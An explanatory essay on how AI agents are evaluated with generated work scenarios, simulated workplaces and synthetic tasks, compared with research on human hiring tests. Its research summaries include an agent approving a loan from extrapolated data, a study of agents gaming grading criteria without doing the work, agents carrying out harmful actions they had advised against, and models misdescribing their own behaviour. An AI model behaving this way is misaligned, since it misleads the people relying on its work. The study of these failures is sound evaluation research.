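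The test also measures how agents cope with software faults. The researchers instruct the simulator to produce these faults, by default two that each last for two tool calls. The table shows averages for nine of the models.

| Condition | What the simulator does | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | Responds normally | 67.5% |
| Visible faults | Returns errors such as "service unavailable" | 62.6% |
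| Hidden faults | Returns incomplete or outdated data without a warning | 53.4% |
| Mixed | Produces both kinds | 54.4% |

In one case with hidden faults, an agent had to assess the finances of a property with 15 flats, but the tool returned data for only two. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the missing data, requested it again and found that the property's income was 1.19 times its debt payments, just below the required 1.20. Kimi K2.5 also requested the data again, but the fault was still active. The model then extrapolated from the two flats to the other 13, calculated a ratio of 1.72 and approved a property that should have failed.

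Unlike self-contained scenarios, simulated workplaces can test whether a model detects missing information. However, the faults are milder than many at work, because the agent always gets the correct data if it keeps trying. An accountant may never receive a missing invoice and then has to decide what to do without it.

### What happens when the simulator changes

To find out how much the results depend on the simulator, Hu and colleagues tested eight agents with three different models playing the workplace.

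| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 68.6% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 66.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.8% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 65.2% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
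| **Average** | **67.9%** | **63.4%** | **29.3%** |

The average falls by more than half when GPT-5.2 is the simulator, although the agents and tasks are the same. A statement such as "agents can complete two-thirds of these tasks" is therefore true only for one simulator.

Hu and colleagues blame GPT-5.2's poor simulation and say that in their three examples, the agent's strategy was correct. The examples are less clear than that:

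- **Emergency department.** GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them. But the instructions told the agent to use the room that another patient had just left, so the agent made a mistake too.
- **Staff roster.** GPT-5.2 left out a database specialist at level 2. According to the printed record, the agent had searched only for staff at level 3 or above, so leaving out the specialist was correct.
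- **Product return.** GPT-5.2 rejected a return because the 30-day limit had passed. The product had arrived in 2023 and the simulator assumed that it was 2026. The task didn't call for a date check, but a real shop might well make one.

Another reason for the drop is that the researchers used only Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator when they confirmed that the tasks were solvable. A task can depend on details that Gemini supplies and another simulator doesn't. This favours Gemini in the comparison, and the researchers recommend checking solvability again after a change of simulator. Until someone repeats the selection with GPT-5.2, no one can tell how much of the drop comes from bad simulation.

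The ranking of the agents changes less. The Gemini and Qwen simulators give the same order in 24 of 28 pairs of agents, which Hu and colleagues take to confirm that a capable simulator gives reliable rankings. But by the scores in the table, Gemini and GPT-5.2 also agree in 21 of 28 pairs, with one tie. The researchers consider GPT-5.2 a bad simulator, so agreement is weak evidence that a simulator is realistic. It may only mean that stronger models do better in almost any environment, even one full of errors.

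### Generated scenarios as training material

AI developers use the same methods to make tasks for training models. *WorkGenesis* starts from 65 O*NET occupations and uses one model, GLM-5.2, at every stage. *WorkFactory* (2026) starts from occupations, documented skills, or real documents. When it starts from a document, a model infers what request could have led to it.

*NEXFORGE* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from a paragraph describing the desired ability. An agent searches the web to find out what such work involves and how common each type of task is. The pipeline then combines task types with invented situations, finds or creates the necessary files, and has a strong model attempt each task. A smaller model learns by imitating those attempts. The tasks have no answer keys, and attempts that fail can stay in the training data if they contain useful steps. For this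 reason, the researchers say the tasks can't serve as a benchmark.

Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a stricter process for the company's model Beam. Each task starts from a real professional document and an occupation with its O*NET code. An agent adds an instruction written as if by a manager, further reference documents, model solutions and weighted grading criteria. The original document stays unchanged, so at least part of the material comes from real work.

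An agent has up to ten attempts to get each task past a series of automatic checks and a model judge. The judge belongs to the same model family as the agent, so a model from another family then votes on the tasks that passed, and it kept only about 42% of them. The second model may be too strict, but the result is still a reason for caution about pipelines such as MIT's, in which one model both writes and filters the scenarios.

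Reflection AI also looks for tasks that reward the wrong behaviour. An agent sees the grading criteria and tries to earn points without doing the work. Two judges then assess the result, one by the criteria and the other by whether it achieves the purpose of the task. If they disagree, the criteria may be faulty. Benchmark designers could use this check too, since an agent can meet every criterion and still produce an unusable report.

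### Whether the training carries over to work

Training on generated tasks may raise scores on generated tests more than performance at work, because the tasks and tests share many conventions. In both, the request states what to deliver, the files contain what the agent needs, the tools work as documented, and a judge goes through a list of criteria. A model trained on thousands of such tasks will have learned these conventions, even if the test items were not in its training data. At work, it would have to handle requests that change halfway through, files that nobody has prepared and colleagues who disagree about the goal.

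Training on generated tasks can also improve a model's performance on tasks written by people. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 generated office tasks and tested it on GDPval, whose tasks come from human experts. Its Elo rating, which is based on how often a model's work beats that of others, rose from 813 to 1338. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 95% of comparisons with its earlier version.

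This result may overstate the gain in professional skill, for three reasons. First, training started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little training in carrying out requests, so much of the gain may come from learning to deliver a finished file at all. Second, a language model judged the comparisons. Third, the training and the test cover much the same kinds of work, although Zhao and colleagues say that they did not use GDPval to construct the data. The description used to generate the tasks specifies "high-output industries" such as real estate, government and manufacturing, and GDPval covers the sectors that contribute most to American GDP.

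The gains also leveled off quickly. With 22,000 tasks instead of 2,000, the rating rose by only another 46 points, to 1384. This may be because the first tasks mainly taught the model how to handle such assignments, or because the small model had reached its limits.

An experiment with command-line tasks suggests that realistic situations contribute little to training. The base model solved 22.5% of the problems in Terminal-Bench, a test in which programs check whether the solutions work. It solved 43.8% after training on 2,000 tasks with specific situations, and 42.7% after training on tasks that all had the same neutral text instead, a difference well within the margin of error. The model seems to have learned how to use the command line, and hardly anything from the invented workplaces. Nobody has reported the same experiment for office work, where knowledge of the workplace should matter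 more.

The results Reflection AI reports for Beam can't settle the question, because they include neither a GDPval score nor results on real freelance projects. A direct study would test a model before and after this kind of training, using three sets of tasks from the same occupations: generated scenarios, tasks written by experts, and assignments from real employers. If the gain were largest on the generated scenarios and smallest on the real assignments, familiarity with the format would be a likely cause. Without such a test, a high score on generated scenarios is harder to interpret for a model that has trained on similar ones, and comparisons with models that haven't may be unfair.

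## Machine-written tests compared with tests written by people

A generated test may be easier or harder than one written by people, even for models that have never trained on generated tasks. Researchers have checked this by giving the same models both kinds of test on the same subject, mostly in reading, document search and factual knowledge. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for work scenarios, so the evidence about them is indirect.

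### Valid questions can still be too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests: CondaQA, which covers what follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage, and DROP, which requires counting, comparing or arithmetic. The instructions given to the paid writers of the original questions worked badly as prompts, so the team rewrote the prompts several times and added filters. One of the researchers judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid under the original guidelines.

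Sixteen language-technology researchers compared human-written and generated questions without being told which was which. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones valid. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. They also slightly preferred the generated questions, perhaps because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

Five models then answered both versions. CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and DROP scores measure, out of 100, how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

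| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| **Average** | **74.1** | **80.9** | **60.7** | **81.6** |

The 21-point gap on DROP is probably exaggerated, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human-written DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The team also dropped generated questions if people disagreed about the answer, which may have removed some of the hardest. The seven-point gap on CondaQA is more believable, but it is based on only 59 generated questions.

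The gap may be a different size for work scenarios. Reading questions have short, fixed answers, while the difficulty of a scenario also depends on how strictly someone grades the result. GPT-4 Turbo is also much weaker than GPT-5, which wrote the MIT scenarios. But expert approval probably doesn't show that a work scenario is hard enough either. The 16 researchers saw both versions side by side and still rated the easier one at least as highly. Workers in the MIT survey see only the generated scenario, so they are even less likely to notice that it is easier than a real assignment.

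Model judges have the same weakness. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judges ranked science problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, on clarity and depth of reasoning. Both judges came from the same model families as the generators, which may have biased the ranking toward the generated problems.

Generated items aren't always easier, though. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests 13 models on contradictory documents. The models recognised 36.0% of 27 natural contradictions and 32.2% of 282 generated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 27 natural cases, the first figure has a standard error of about nine points, so the two sets could still differ considerably in difficulty. The models' answers also stayed closer to the documents in the natural cases, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.68 in the generated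 ones.

### When generated tests rank models correctly

A test that is too easy could still put models in the right order. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

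In the table above, the five models' scores on the human-written and generated tests have a rank correlation of 1 for DROP and −0.3 for CondaQA, although the same generator wrote both generated tests. GPT-4o came last on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones. Much of this could be chance, since a score based on 59 questions has a standard error of about five points.

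Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, made a larger comparison, using 100 passages from each of 12 human-written question sets. A generator model listed the topics in each passage and wrote a question and an answer for each topic. They tried 13 models as generators and gave the tests to the same 13 models. The table shows the rank correlation with the human-written questions for some of the generators.

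| Generator | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.91 applies only to multiple-choice questions. It falls to 0.61 for open-ended questions, which are more like work scenarios. A more capable model is also not always a better generator, as GPT-4.1 did much worse than the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Researchers who want a reliable generator therefore have to compare its questions with human-written ones first, which reduces the saving.

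Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and it wrote the incorrect answer choices. This may have made the two kinds of test more alike. The results were nearly the same when two other models did the rewording, but that doesn't show what the results would have been with the original wording.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that every model scored close to 100%. Detail that gives away part of the answer is a likelier cause than length alone, since the generated CondaQA questions were easier than the human-written ones despite being shorter (18 words on average, compared with 27). The lists of requirements in the MIT scenarios may make them easier in the same way.

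In a second test, Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from textbooks in six subjects. Results on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with results on MMLU-Pro, a well-known knowledge test. They checked 120 of the questions by hand and found nine that were badly formed or had a wrong answer. They may have been slightly too strict, because they rejected one answer partly for naming chromium oxide as the protective film on stainless steel where the textbook had only "an oxide layer", although the film does consist mainly of chromium oxide.

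These generators worked from a passage or textbook that contained the answer, so the model only had to turn it into a question, and a reviewer could check the result against the source. A scenario generator has to invent the facts, which leaves more room for its own tendencies to affect the ranking. For work scenarios, the correlation is therefore more likely to be below 0.91 than above it.

### Comparing search settings and comparing models

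*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) is the study closest to everyday office use. It tested systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model write an answer. It used four collections, each with 94 to 100 questions written by people and 100 written by GPT-4o. Two collections came from Wikipedia. For the other two, the human questions were ones people had asked in-house chatbots at Pega, a software company.

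In the first experiment, the team varied only the search, for example by passing one, five or ten sections of text to the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of setups that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.84 when they scored answers by one measure of word overlap, and 0.67 when they used either a second measure of word overlap or similarity of meaning.

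In the second experiment, the search stayed the same and up to five models wrote the answers. The two kinds of question now often produced different rankings of the models, and τ was negative for some collections and measures.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Four settings make six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that the tests agreed on the order of five of the six. More text also usually led to better answers, so almost any set of answerable questions would have produced a similar order. The second result matters more for work scenarios, which are meant to measure models. It comes from only four or five models per collection, too few to test for statistical significance, but it is a reason not to rely on generated questions for close comparisons between models.

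Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes, and both could affect work scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the questions and was also one of the models compared, so the questions may have suited its style. The 13-task comparison of generated exams had the same problem. The generated questions were also simpler and more specific than those from real users, who asked things like "What is a query in data connection?" and left the model to work out what they needed to know. A self-contained work scenario also removes that difficulty.

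### Search systems built on language models

Generated tests may also favour one type of system over another. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, using data from a 2023 search engine competition. People wrote 51 of the 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Both human experts and GPT-4 rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 0 to 3.

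Search systems generally scored higher on the generated queries than on those written by people. GPT-4 also gave scores that were, on average, 0.28 points higher than the experts' scores. The researchers conclude that generated tests often overestimate systems built on language models, especially when a model also judges the results.

The evidence for favouritism is weaker than the evidence for leniency. In a statistical model of the scores, GPT-4 as judge gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on one performance measure that runs from 0 to 1, and no significant advantage on another. The model did not test whether GPT-based systems do especially well on queries written by GPT-4. The claim that they do is based on comparing plots of results from only 18 queries. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias affects absolute scores more than comparisons between systems.

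Finding relevant passages is very different from drawing up a roster, but tests of either can be biased if a model writes the tasks or judges the results. The MIT survey avoids the second source of bias by having workers grade the answers. In tests such as *OccuBench*, models do both, so both biases are possible.

### A knowledge quiz for 116 occupations

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) is more closely related to work. Its 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 O*NET occupations, and the answers come from 187 websites of regulators, licensing bodies, professional associations and similar organisations. GPT-4o selected short passages and turned each into a question with six options, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did most of the checking. One question asks what limit on anaesthetic gas in the air a vet should observe. The answer, from a workplace safety guideline, is 2 parts per million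 over at most an hour.

Fifteen models took the quiz without internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 33.3%. Guessing would give 16.7%. These scores don't measure the share of professional knowledge the models have, because the pipeline removed every question that three smaller models all answered correctly. With web search, the best models scored 78% to 80%. That is arguably the fairer result, since a vet who had forgotten the limit would look it up too.

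During development of the pipeline, two people judged a sample of the questions, and the automatic checks agreed with them on about 67%. That is not much better than the 58% expected if the people and the checks had each accepted 70% of the questions at random (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). However, each correct answer has to follow from a quoted passage, so a poor question is more likely to have implausible wrong options than a wrong answer marked as correct. Agreement was also limited in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), where one person rated 50 generated tasks for conversational agents. The correlations between these ratings and those of three model judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.67.

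To support the quiz's validity, Krishnan and colleagues compared its ranking of models with that of the expert-written GDPval. The rank correlation was 0.90, but only five models had taken both tests. With five models, 0.90 means that the rankings are identical except that two neighbouring models are swapped. Five of the 120 possible orders agree at least this well, so a random order would do so one time in 24. A comparison with GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is more convincing, with a correlation of 0.92 across 11 models.

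### Why the same ranking does not mean the same ability

The agreement between these rankings is probably real, but the tests have little in common. In GDPval, models produce finished pieces of work, while in *ORQA* they choose one of six answers. A model that knows every exposure limit might still be unable to write a useful safety report.

As with the simulated workplaces, the most likely explanation for the agreement is that stronger models do better at almost everything. If five children are aged 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, their shoe sizes and vocabularies will probably put them in the same order. Shoe size predicts vocabulary here only because both increase with age, so it would be useless for comparing children of the same age. Agreement between AI tests is also least informative when the models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, because almost any test would rank models that far apart in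 the same order.

*ORQA*'s results for individual occupations show how much it differs from GDPval. Nine occupations appear in both tests. The table groups them by how often models matched or beat professionals on GDPval, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the *ORQA* quiz scores.

| GDPval result | Occupations and their *ORQA* scores | Average *ORQA* score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Personal financial advisers 64.2%, lawyers 42.2%, real estate sales agents 32.6% | 46% |
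| 25% to 49% | Industrial engineers 94.1%, mechanical engineers 67.5%, software developers 65.9%, financial managers 57.0%, real estate brokers 28.4% | 63% |
| Below 25% | Nurse practitioners 82.8% | 83% |

Krishnan and colleagues see broad agreement between the quiz and GDPval across occupations, with some exceptions, but the occupations in which models did best on GDPval have the lowest average quiz scores. The quiz has only three to nine questions per occupation, so this could easily be chance and doesn't show that the tests contradict each other. The quiz ranks the models almost as GDPval does, but these results give no reason to think that the quiz can be used to identify which occupations' work AI does well.

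A rank correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. In this invented example, five models take a test of generated scenarios and then do real assignments from the same occupation.

| Model | Success on generated scenarios | Success on real assignments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 81% | 27% |
| C | 72% | 24% |
| D | 60% | 20% |
| E | 45% | 15% |

The rank correlation is 1, but every model succeeds three times as often on the scenarios as on the test written by people. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also 1, because the scores are exactly proportional, so it doesn't show the difference either. A company that only wants to know which model to buy could use either test, but a researcher who concluded from the scenarios that AI can do 90% of the work would overstate the share by a factor of three.

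Average scores alone can't show whether two tests measure the same ability. One check is to change something about the models, such as giving them web search, and see whether scores on both tests change. Web search greatly raises *ORQA* scores, so if it hardly changed GDPval scores, the two tests would depend on different abilities. Another check is to compare models of similar overall strength, because general progress can't explain differences in their scores.

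### Lack of variety

Average scores and rankings can both look right even when a test covers only a narrow range of situations. Language models tend to repeat themselves, and the clearest evidence comes from fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included the names Elias and Mara and the professions clockmaker and librarian.

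Telling a model to avoid what it overuses may not make its writing more varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 44,782 stories from 20 models, reports that banning overused names only led models to overuse others. A procedure that checked names as the model generated them and rejected repeated ones removed up to 95% of the repetition. Names hardly matter in a work scenario, but a model could repeat settings in the same way, placing a task in hotels again and again when people also do it in hospitals and warehouses.

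Generated problems repeat the same kinds of task too, which is more serious for a test. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics problems from six models with 1,477 problems from a published school curriculum. About 49% of the human-written problems required students to calculate something, compared with 81% of the generated ones. Fewer than 1% of the generated problems required students to analyse someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% required them to connect different representations, such as an equation and a graph.

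The team then asked the models for varied sets of 20 problems at a time. The share of calculation problems fell to 64%, but the rarest types stayed rare. When the researchers masked names, numbers and variables, the strongest models lost between a quarter and a half of their improvement in one measure of wording. Six rosters that differed only in staff numbers and room counts would look varied in the same superficial way.

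School problems are a useful comparison because, like work scenarios, they have to fit a given topic and be solvable. If GPT-5 also tends to write tidy problems with a definite result, its scenarios will contain too many calculations and schedules and too few disputes about what went wrong. The restaurant bill fits this pattern, but one example can't establish it.

For work scenarios, developers mostly report how many categories their tasks cover. The 20,000 tasks in *WorkGenesis* are spread evenly over 65 occupations, about 300 for each. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) reports that its 64,888 generated work environments cover 14 areas of application and 17 abilities. These counts show that every category on the developers' list has tasks, but not whether the 300 or so tasks for one occupation are different situations or many versions of the same few.

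Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measurement within one job in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. They generated prompts in which social workers describe a classroom situation and ask a chatbot for questions to discuss with the teacher. With six social workers, they listed the people, observations and interpretations that such a prompt can involve. They then measured how many combinations of these appeared among 100 generated prompts.

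The prompts covered 16% of the combinations when the model was given a two-sentence description of the work and three examples, and 23% when it was given the full list and a detailed description. The first set also missed a concept that these social workers often use, a child's "brainstate". Some combinations may hardly ever occur, so the share of the actual work that the prompts covered could be higher. The researchers had only 16 human-written prompts, too few to show which combinations are common in practice.

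Six social workers also reviewed a few prompts from each set. They generally found the situations realistic, and one had seen all of them in classrooms that year. Truong and colleagues did not use these interviews to judge variety, because five examples are too few to assess the variety of a whole set.

No published study appears to have compared the variety of generated work scenarios with the variety of situations workers face. Researchers could start with 50 task statements and, for each one, ask six experienced workers to describe a recent occasion when they did the task. They could then compare these 300 situations with the six scenarios GPT-5 wrote for each statement, counting the types of workplace, the complications and the kinds of result. If GPT-5's scenarios proved much less varied, a program could pick a workplace and a complication at random from the workers' accounts before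 the model starts to write.

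## What research on hiring tests shows about written job scenarios

Employers have long wanted to know how well applicants would do a job without watching them do it for a year, a problem similar to the one AI researchers face. Many employers test applicants with written job situations, and personnel psychologists have measured how well the scores predict job performance.

### Doing a piece of the job and describing it

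Developing a hiring test normally starts with a job analysis, a study of the tasks in a job and the knowledge and skills they require. O*NET's survey is a job analysis that covers jobs across a whole country, whereas an employer usually analyses one job in one company.

The employer can then build a work sample, in which the applicant does a piece of the job, such as repairing an engine for a mechanic's job. A situational judgement test is cheaper. The applicant reads about a situation at work and says what to do, usually by choosing from a list of responses.

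Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter (1990) popularized this format under the name "low-fidelity simulation", where fidelity means how closely a test resembles the job. They used a job analysis to write situations for entry-level managers in telecommunications. Each situation came with five responses, and test-takers picked the ones they would be most and least likely to choose. Among about 120 managers already in such jobs, scores correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with supervisors' ratings. A follow-up, *Further studies of the low-fidelity simulation* (Motowidlo and Tippins, 1993), found an average correlation of 0.25.

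Generated AI scenarios include both kinds of test. The hotel roster scenario is a work sample because a roster is what the job produces. The tutoring scenario, in which the model outlines how it would help a student, is closer to a situational judgement test.

### How well the tests predict performance

The table compares estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) with the 1998 estimates they replace. Each estimate is the average correlation between test scores and job performance. The last column gives the value that the correlation should exceed in about 90% of settings.

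| Hiring test | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Situational judgement test, "what should you do?" | – | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Situational judgement test, "what would you do?" | – | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

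A correlation of 0.33 is useful but modest. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, the higher scorer of two random applicants has a ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π chance of also being the better worker, where r is the correlation. This is 61% for work samples and 58% for situational judgement tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The old estimate of the correlation for work samples would give 68%.

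These correlations are adjusted for errors in supervisors' ratings. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), the same team's underlying analysis, assumes that such ratings have a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no random error. Before the adjustment, the average correlation was 0.20 for situational judgement tests and 0.26 for work samples. Dividing 0.20 by √0.60 gives the adjusted figure of 0.26 for situational judgement tests.

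The estimate for work samples fell because of better data. The 1998 figure came from a review published in 1974, and the new one comes from a 2005 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 54 studies. All but one of these studies tested people who already had the job, so there is little evidence about actual applicants.

*The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests* (Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of tests in which people judge a single described response instead of choosing among several. Across 20 samples with 3,685 people, test scores correlated 0.18 with job performance, or 0.20 after correction. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, where participants had little at stake.

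Work samples predict job performance only slightly better than situational judgement tests do, although the estimates come from different studies and jobs. For people, describing what to do seems to be nearly as informative as doing it. This is the best argument from hiring research for testing AI with written scenarios, but it depends on a link between describing and doing that may be specific to people.

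### How experts check the content

Predictive studies require performance data on many workers, so test designers also rely on experts' judgement of a test's content. They ask people who know the job how important each task is and how often it comes up, then write more items for the tasks that matter most. Frequency alone would be a bad guide, because a firefighter's test based on it would consist mostly of equipment checks.

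Several experts then rate each item independently. A common measure is the content validity ratio,

CVR = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who consider the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do and 0 if exactly half do. With seven experts, six votes give 0.71 and five give 0.43, so a minimum of 0.71 allows only one expert to disagree.

The designers remove or revise items that score too low. They also check which important tasks have no items.

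### Hiring tests written by language models

In 2008, a situational judgement test for one job in one organisation cost an estimated $60,000 to $120,000 to develop. *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) reports that a language model can write 100 items for a dollar or less. These items measure personality, not skill at a job. In a typical human-written item, two colleagues start to laugh and whisper during your presentation, and you choose a response, such as checking your clothes or carrying on.

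In the largest part of the study, GPT-4 wrote eight items for each of five traits, and 443 people took the test with the items unedited. The table shows how consistently the items for a trait measured the same thing (Cronbach's alpha), how closely 80 people's scores matched when they retook the test two weeks later, and how well the scores agreed with an established personality questionnaire. The last column shows the average content validity ratio for a separate set of items that ChatGPT-5 wrote for the same traits, based on ratings by seven doctoral students in psychology.

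| Trait | Consistency | Retest correlation | Correlation with questionnaire | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gregariousness | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Openness to ideas | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Self-discipline | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

The consistency figures are at least as high as those for a human-written test with 22 items per trait. The expert ratings, however, were a poor guide to how well a trait's items worked. Compliance had the lowest expert rating and the lowest agreement with the questionnaire, but openness to ideas had the highest expert rating and the lowest retest correlation. The comparison is rough because the experts and the test-takers saw different items.

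Links to outside measures were weak. In a group of 130 students, Li and colleagues compared the trait scores with seven other measures, which included depression, aggression and game addiction but not job performance. Only 8 of the 35 correlations were statistically significant, compared with 19 of 35 for the established questionnaire. Li and colleagues point out that the outside measures were also questionnaires, which favours the established one.

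An earlier study had similar results. Krumm, Thiel and colleagues, in *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds* (2024), had ChatGPT write items on gregariousness and gave them to 419 people. Scores correlated at 0.64 with their self-descriptions, compared with 0.69 for a human-written test. However, the original 11 items didn't fit the assumption that they all measured one trait, and the fit became acceptable only after the researchers dropped three of them.

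In the study by Li and colleagues, 25% of the 200 ChatGPT-5 items needed revision because they fell below the minimum of six votes out of seven from the expert raters. Newer models don't seem to have solved this problem, since the average ratio was 0.71 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, although the GPT-4 figure is based on only seven items. Human-written items did much worse, but a program had translated them from German, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people write such items.

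The scenarios in a study of flight attendants are closer to those used to test AI. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Generation of Situational Judgment Tests for Civil Aviation Flight Attendants*, interviewed 30 flight attendants about incidents at work. A program retrieved relevant incidents for each new item, and one of three language models turned them into a situation with four responses. Four experts rated 60 items from 1 to 5. The items averaged 3.76 for the plausibility of the situation and 3.19 for how well they would separate good from weak candidates. Nobody has taken the test yet, so its predictive value is unknown.

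The models had instructions to write both easy and difficult items. On average, the experts rated the difficulty of the "difficult" items at 2.58 and the "easy" ones at 2.33, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The MIT prompt has a rule that a scenario should suit an experienced worker, and this result casts doubt on the rule's effect, because a model may follow it more in wording than in substance. The three models in this study are much weaker than GPT-5, though.

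### Why describing and doing go together in people

People mostly learn to describe good work by doing it. A manager who knows that a trainee shouldn't work alone on a busy Saturday has probably seen it go wrong. Motivation strengthens the link between knowing what to do and doing it. According to a theory that Li and colleagues cite, people who tend to behave in a certain way also know better when that behaviour is useful, so a test of this knowledge indirectly measures the behaviour.

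Employers can also safely assume that an applicant who gives sensible answers can remember what a colleague said an hour ago or notice that an email never arrived. Hiring tests don't cover these abilities because applicants hardly differ in them. AI agents do differ in them, and a model that writes an expert answer can still lose track of a simple task.

Much of a language model's information about work comes from text, including many descriptions of good practice, so it can give the right answer without the experience that a person who answers correctly would usually have. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people. An employer might infer from a score of 81% that an applicant would handle an angry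 customer well, but nobody has shown that the same inference works for a model.

Asking a model what it would do is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' answers about their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with how they behaved, while other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better, at 0.35. When asked what they would do, models seem to describe how AI systems in general behave.

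### Whether the link holds for language models

Several studies from 2026 tested both whether models know what to do in a situation and whether they do it. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), three agents, each a model paired with agent software, were given all the evidence in 100 cases and judged whether a proposed action was permitted. They were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the same cases. This gap overstates the difference between knowing and doing, because every proposed action in the main comparison was permitted, so a model that always approved would have scored 100%. But the agents rejected all 24 examples in a separate check, so they weren't approving everything.

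Models also carry out actions that they recommend against when asked. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where a recorded fact about a person makes an action harmful. When asked about the pages in these tasks, models that reason before answering recommended stopping in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When they did the tasks, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, and in more than 80% of those cases they had recommended stopping when asked.

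*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is the closest example to a job. Four models each managed an electronics importer's stock through 50 simulated half-years. Every week, the model wrote an assessment of the situation and placed an order. Hidden problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, affected the figures it received. A skill score of 0 means the model did as well as a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 means it matched a statistical program given the same information and an exact description of how the simulation works.

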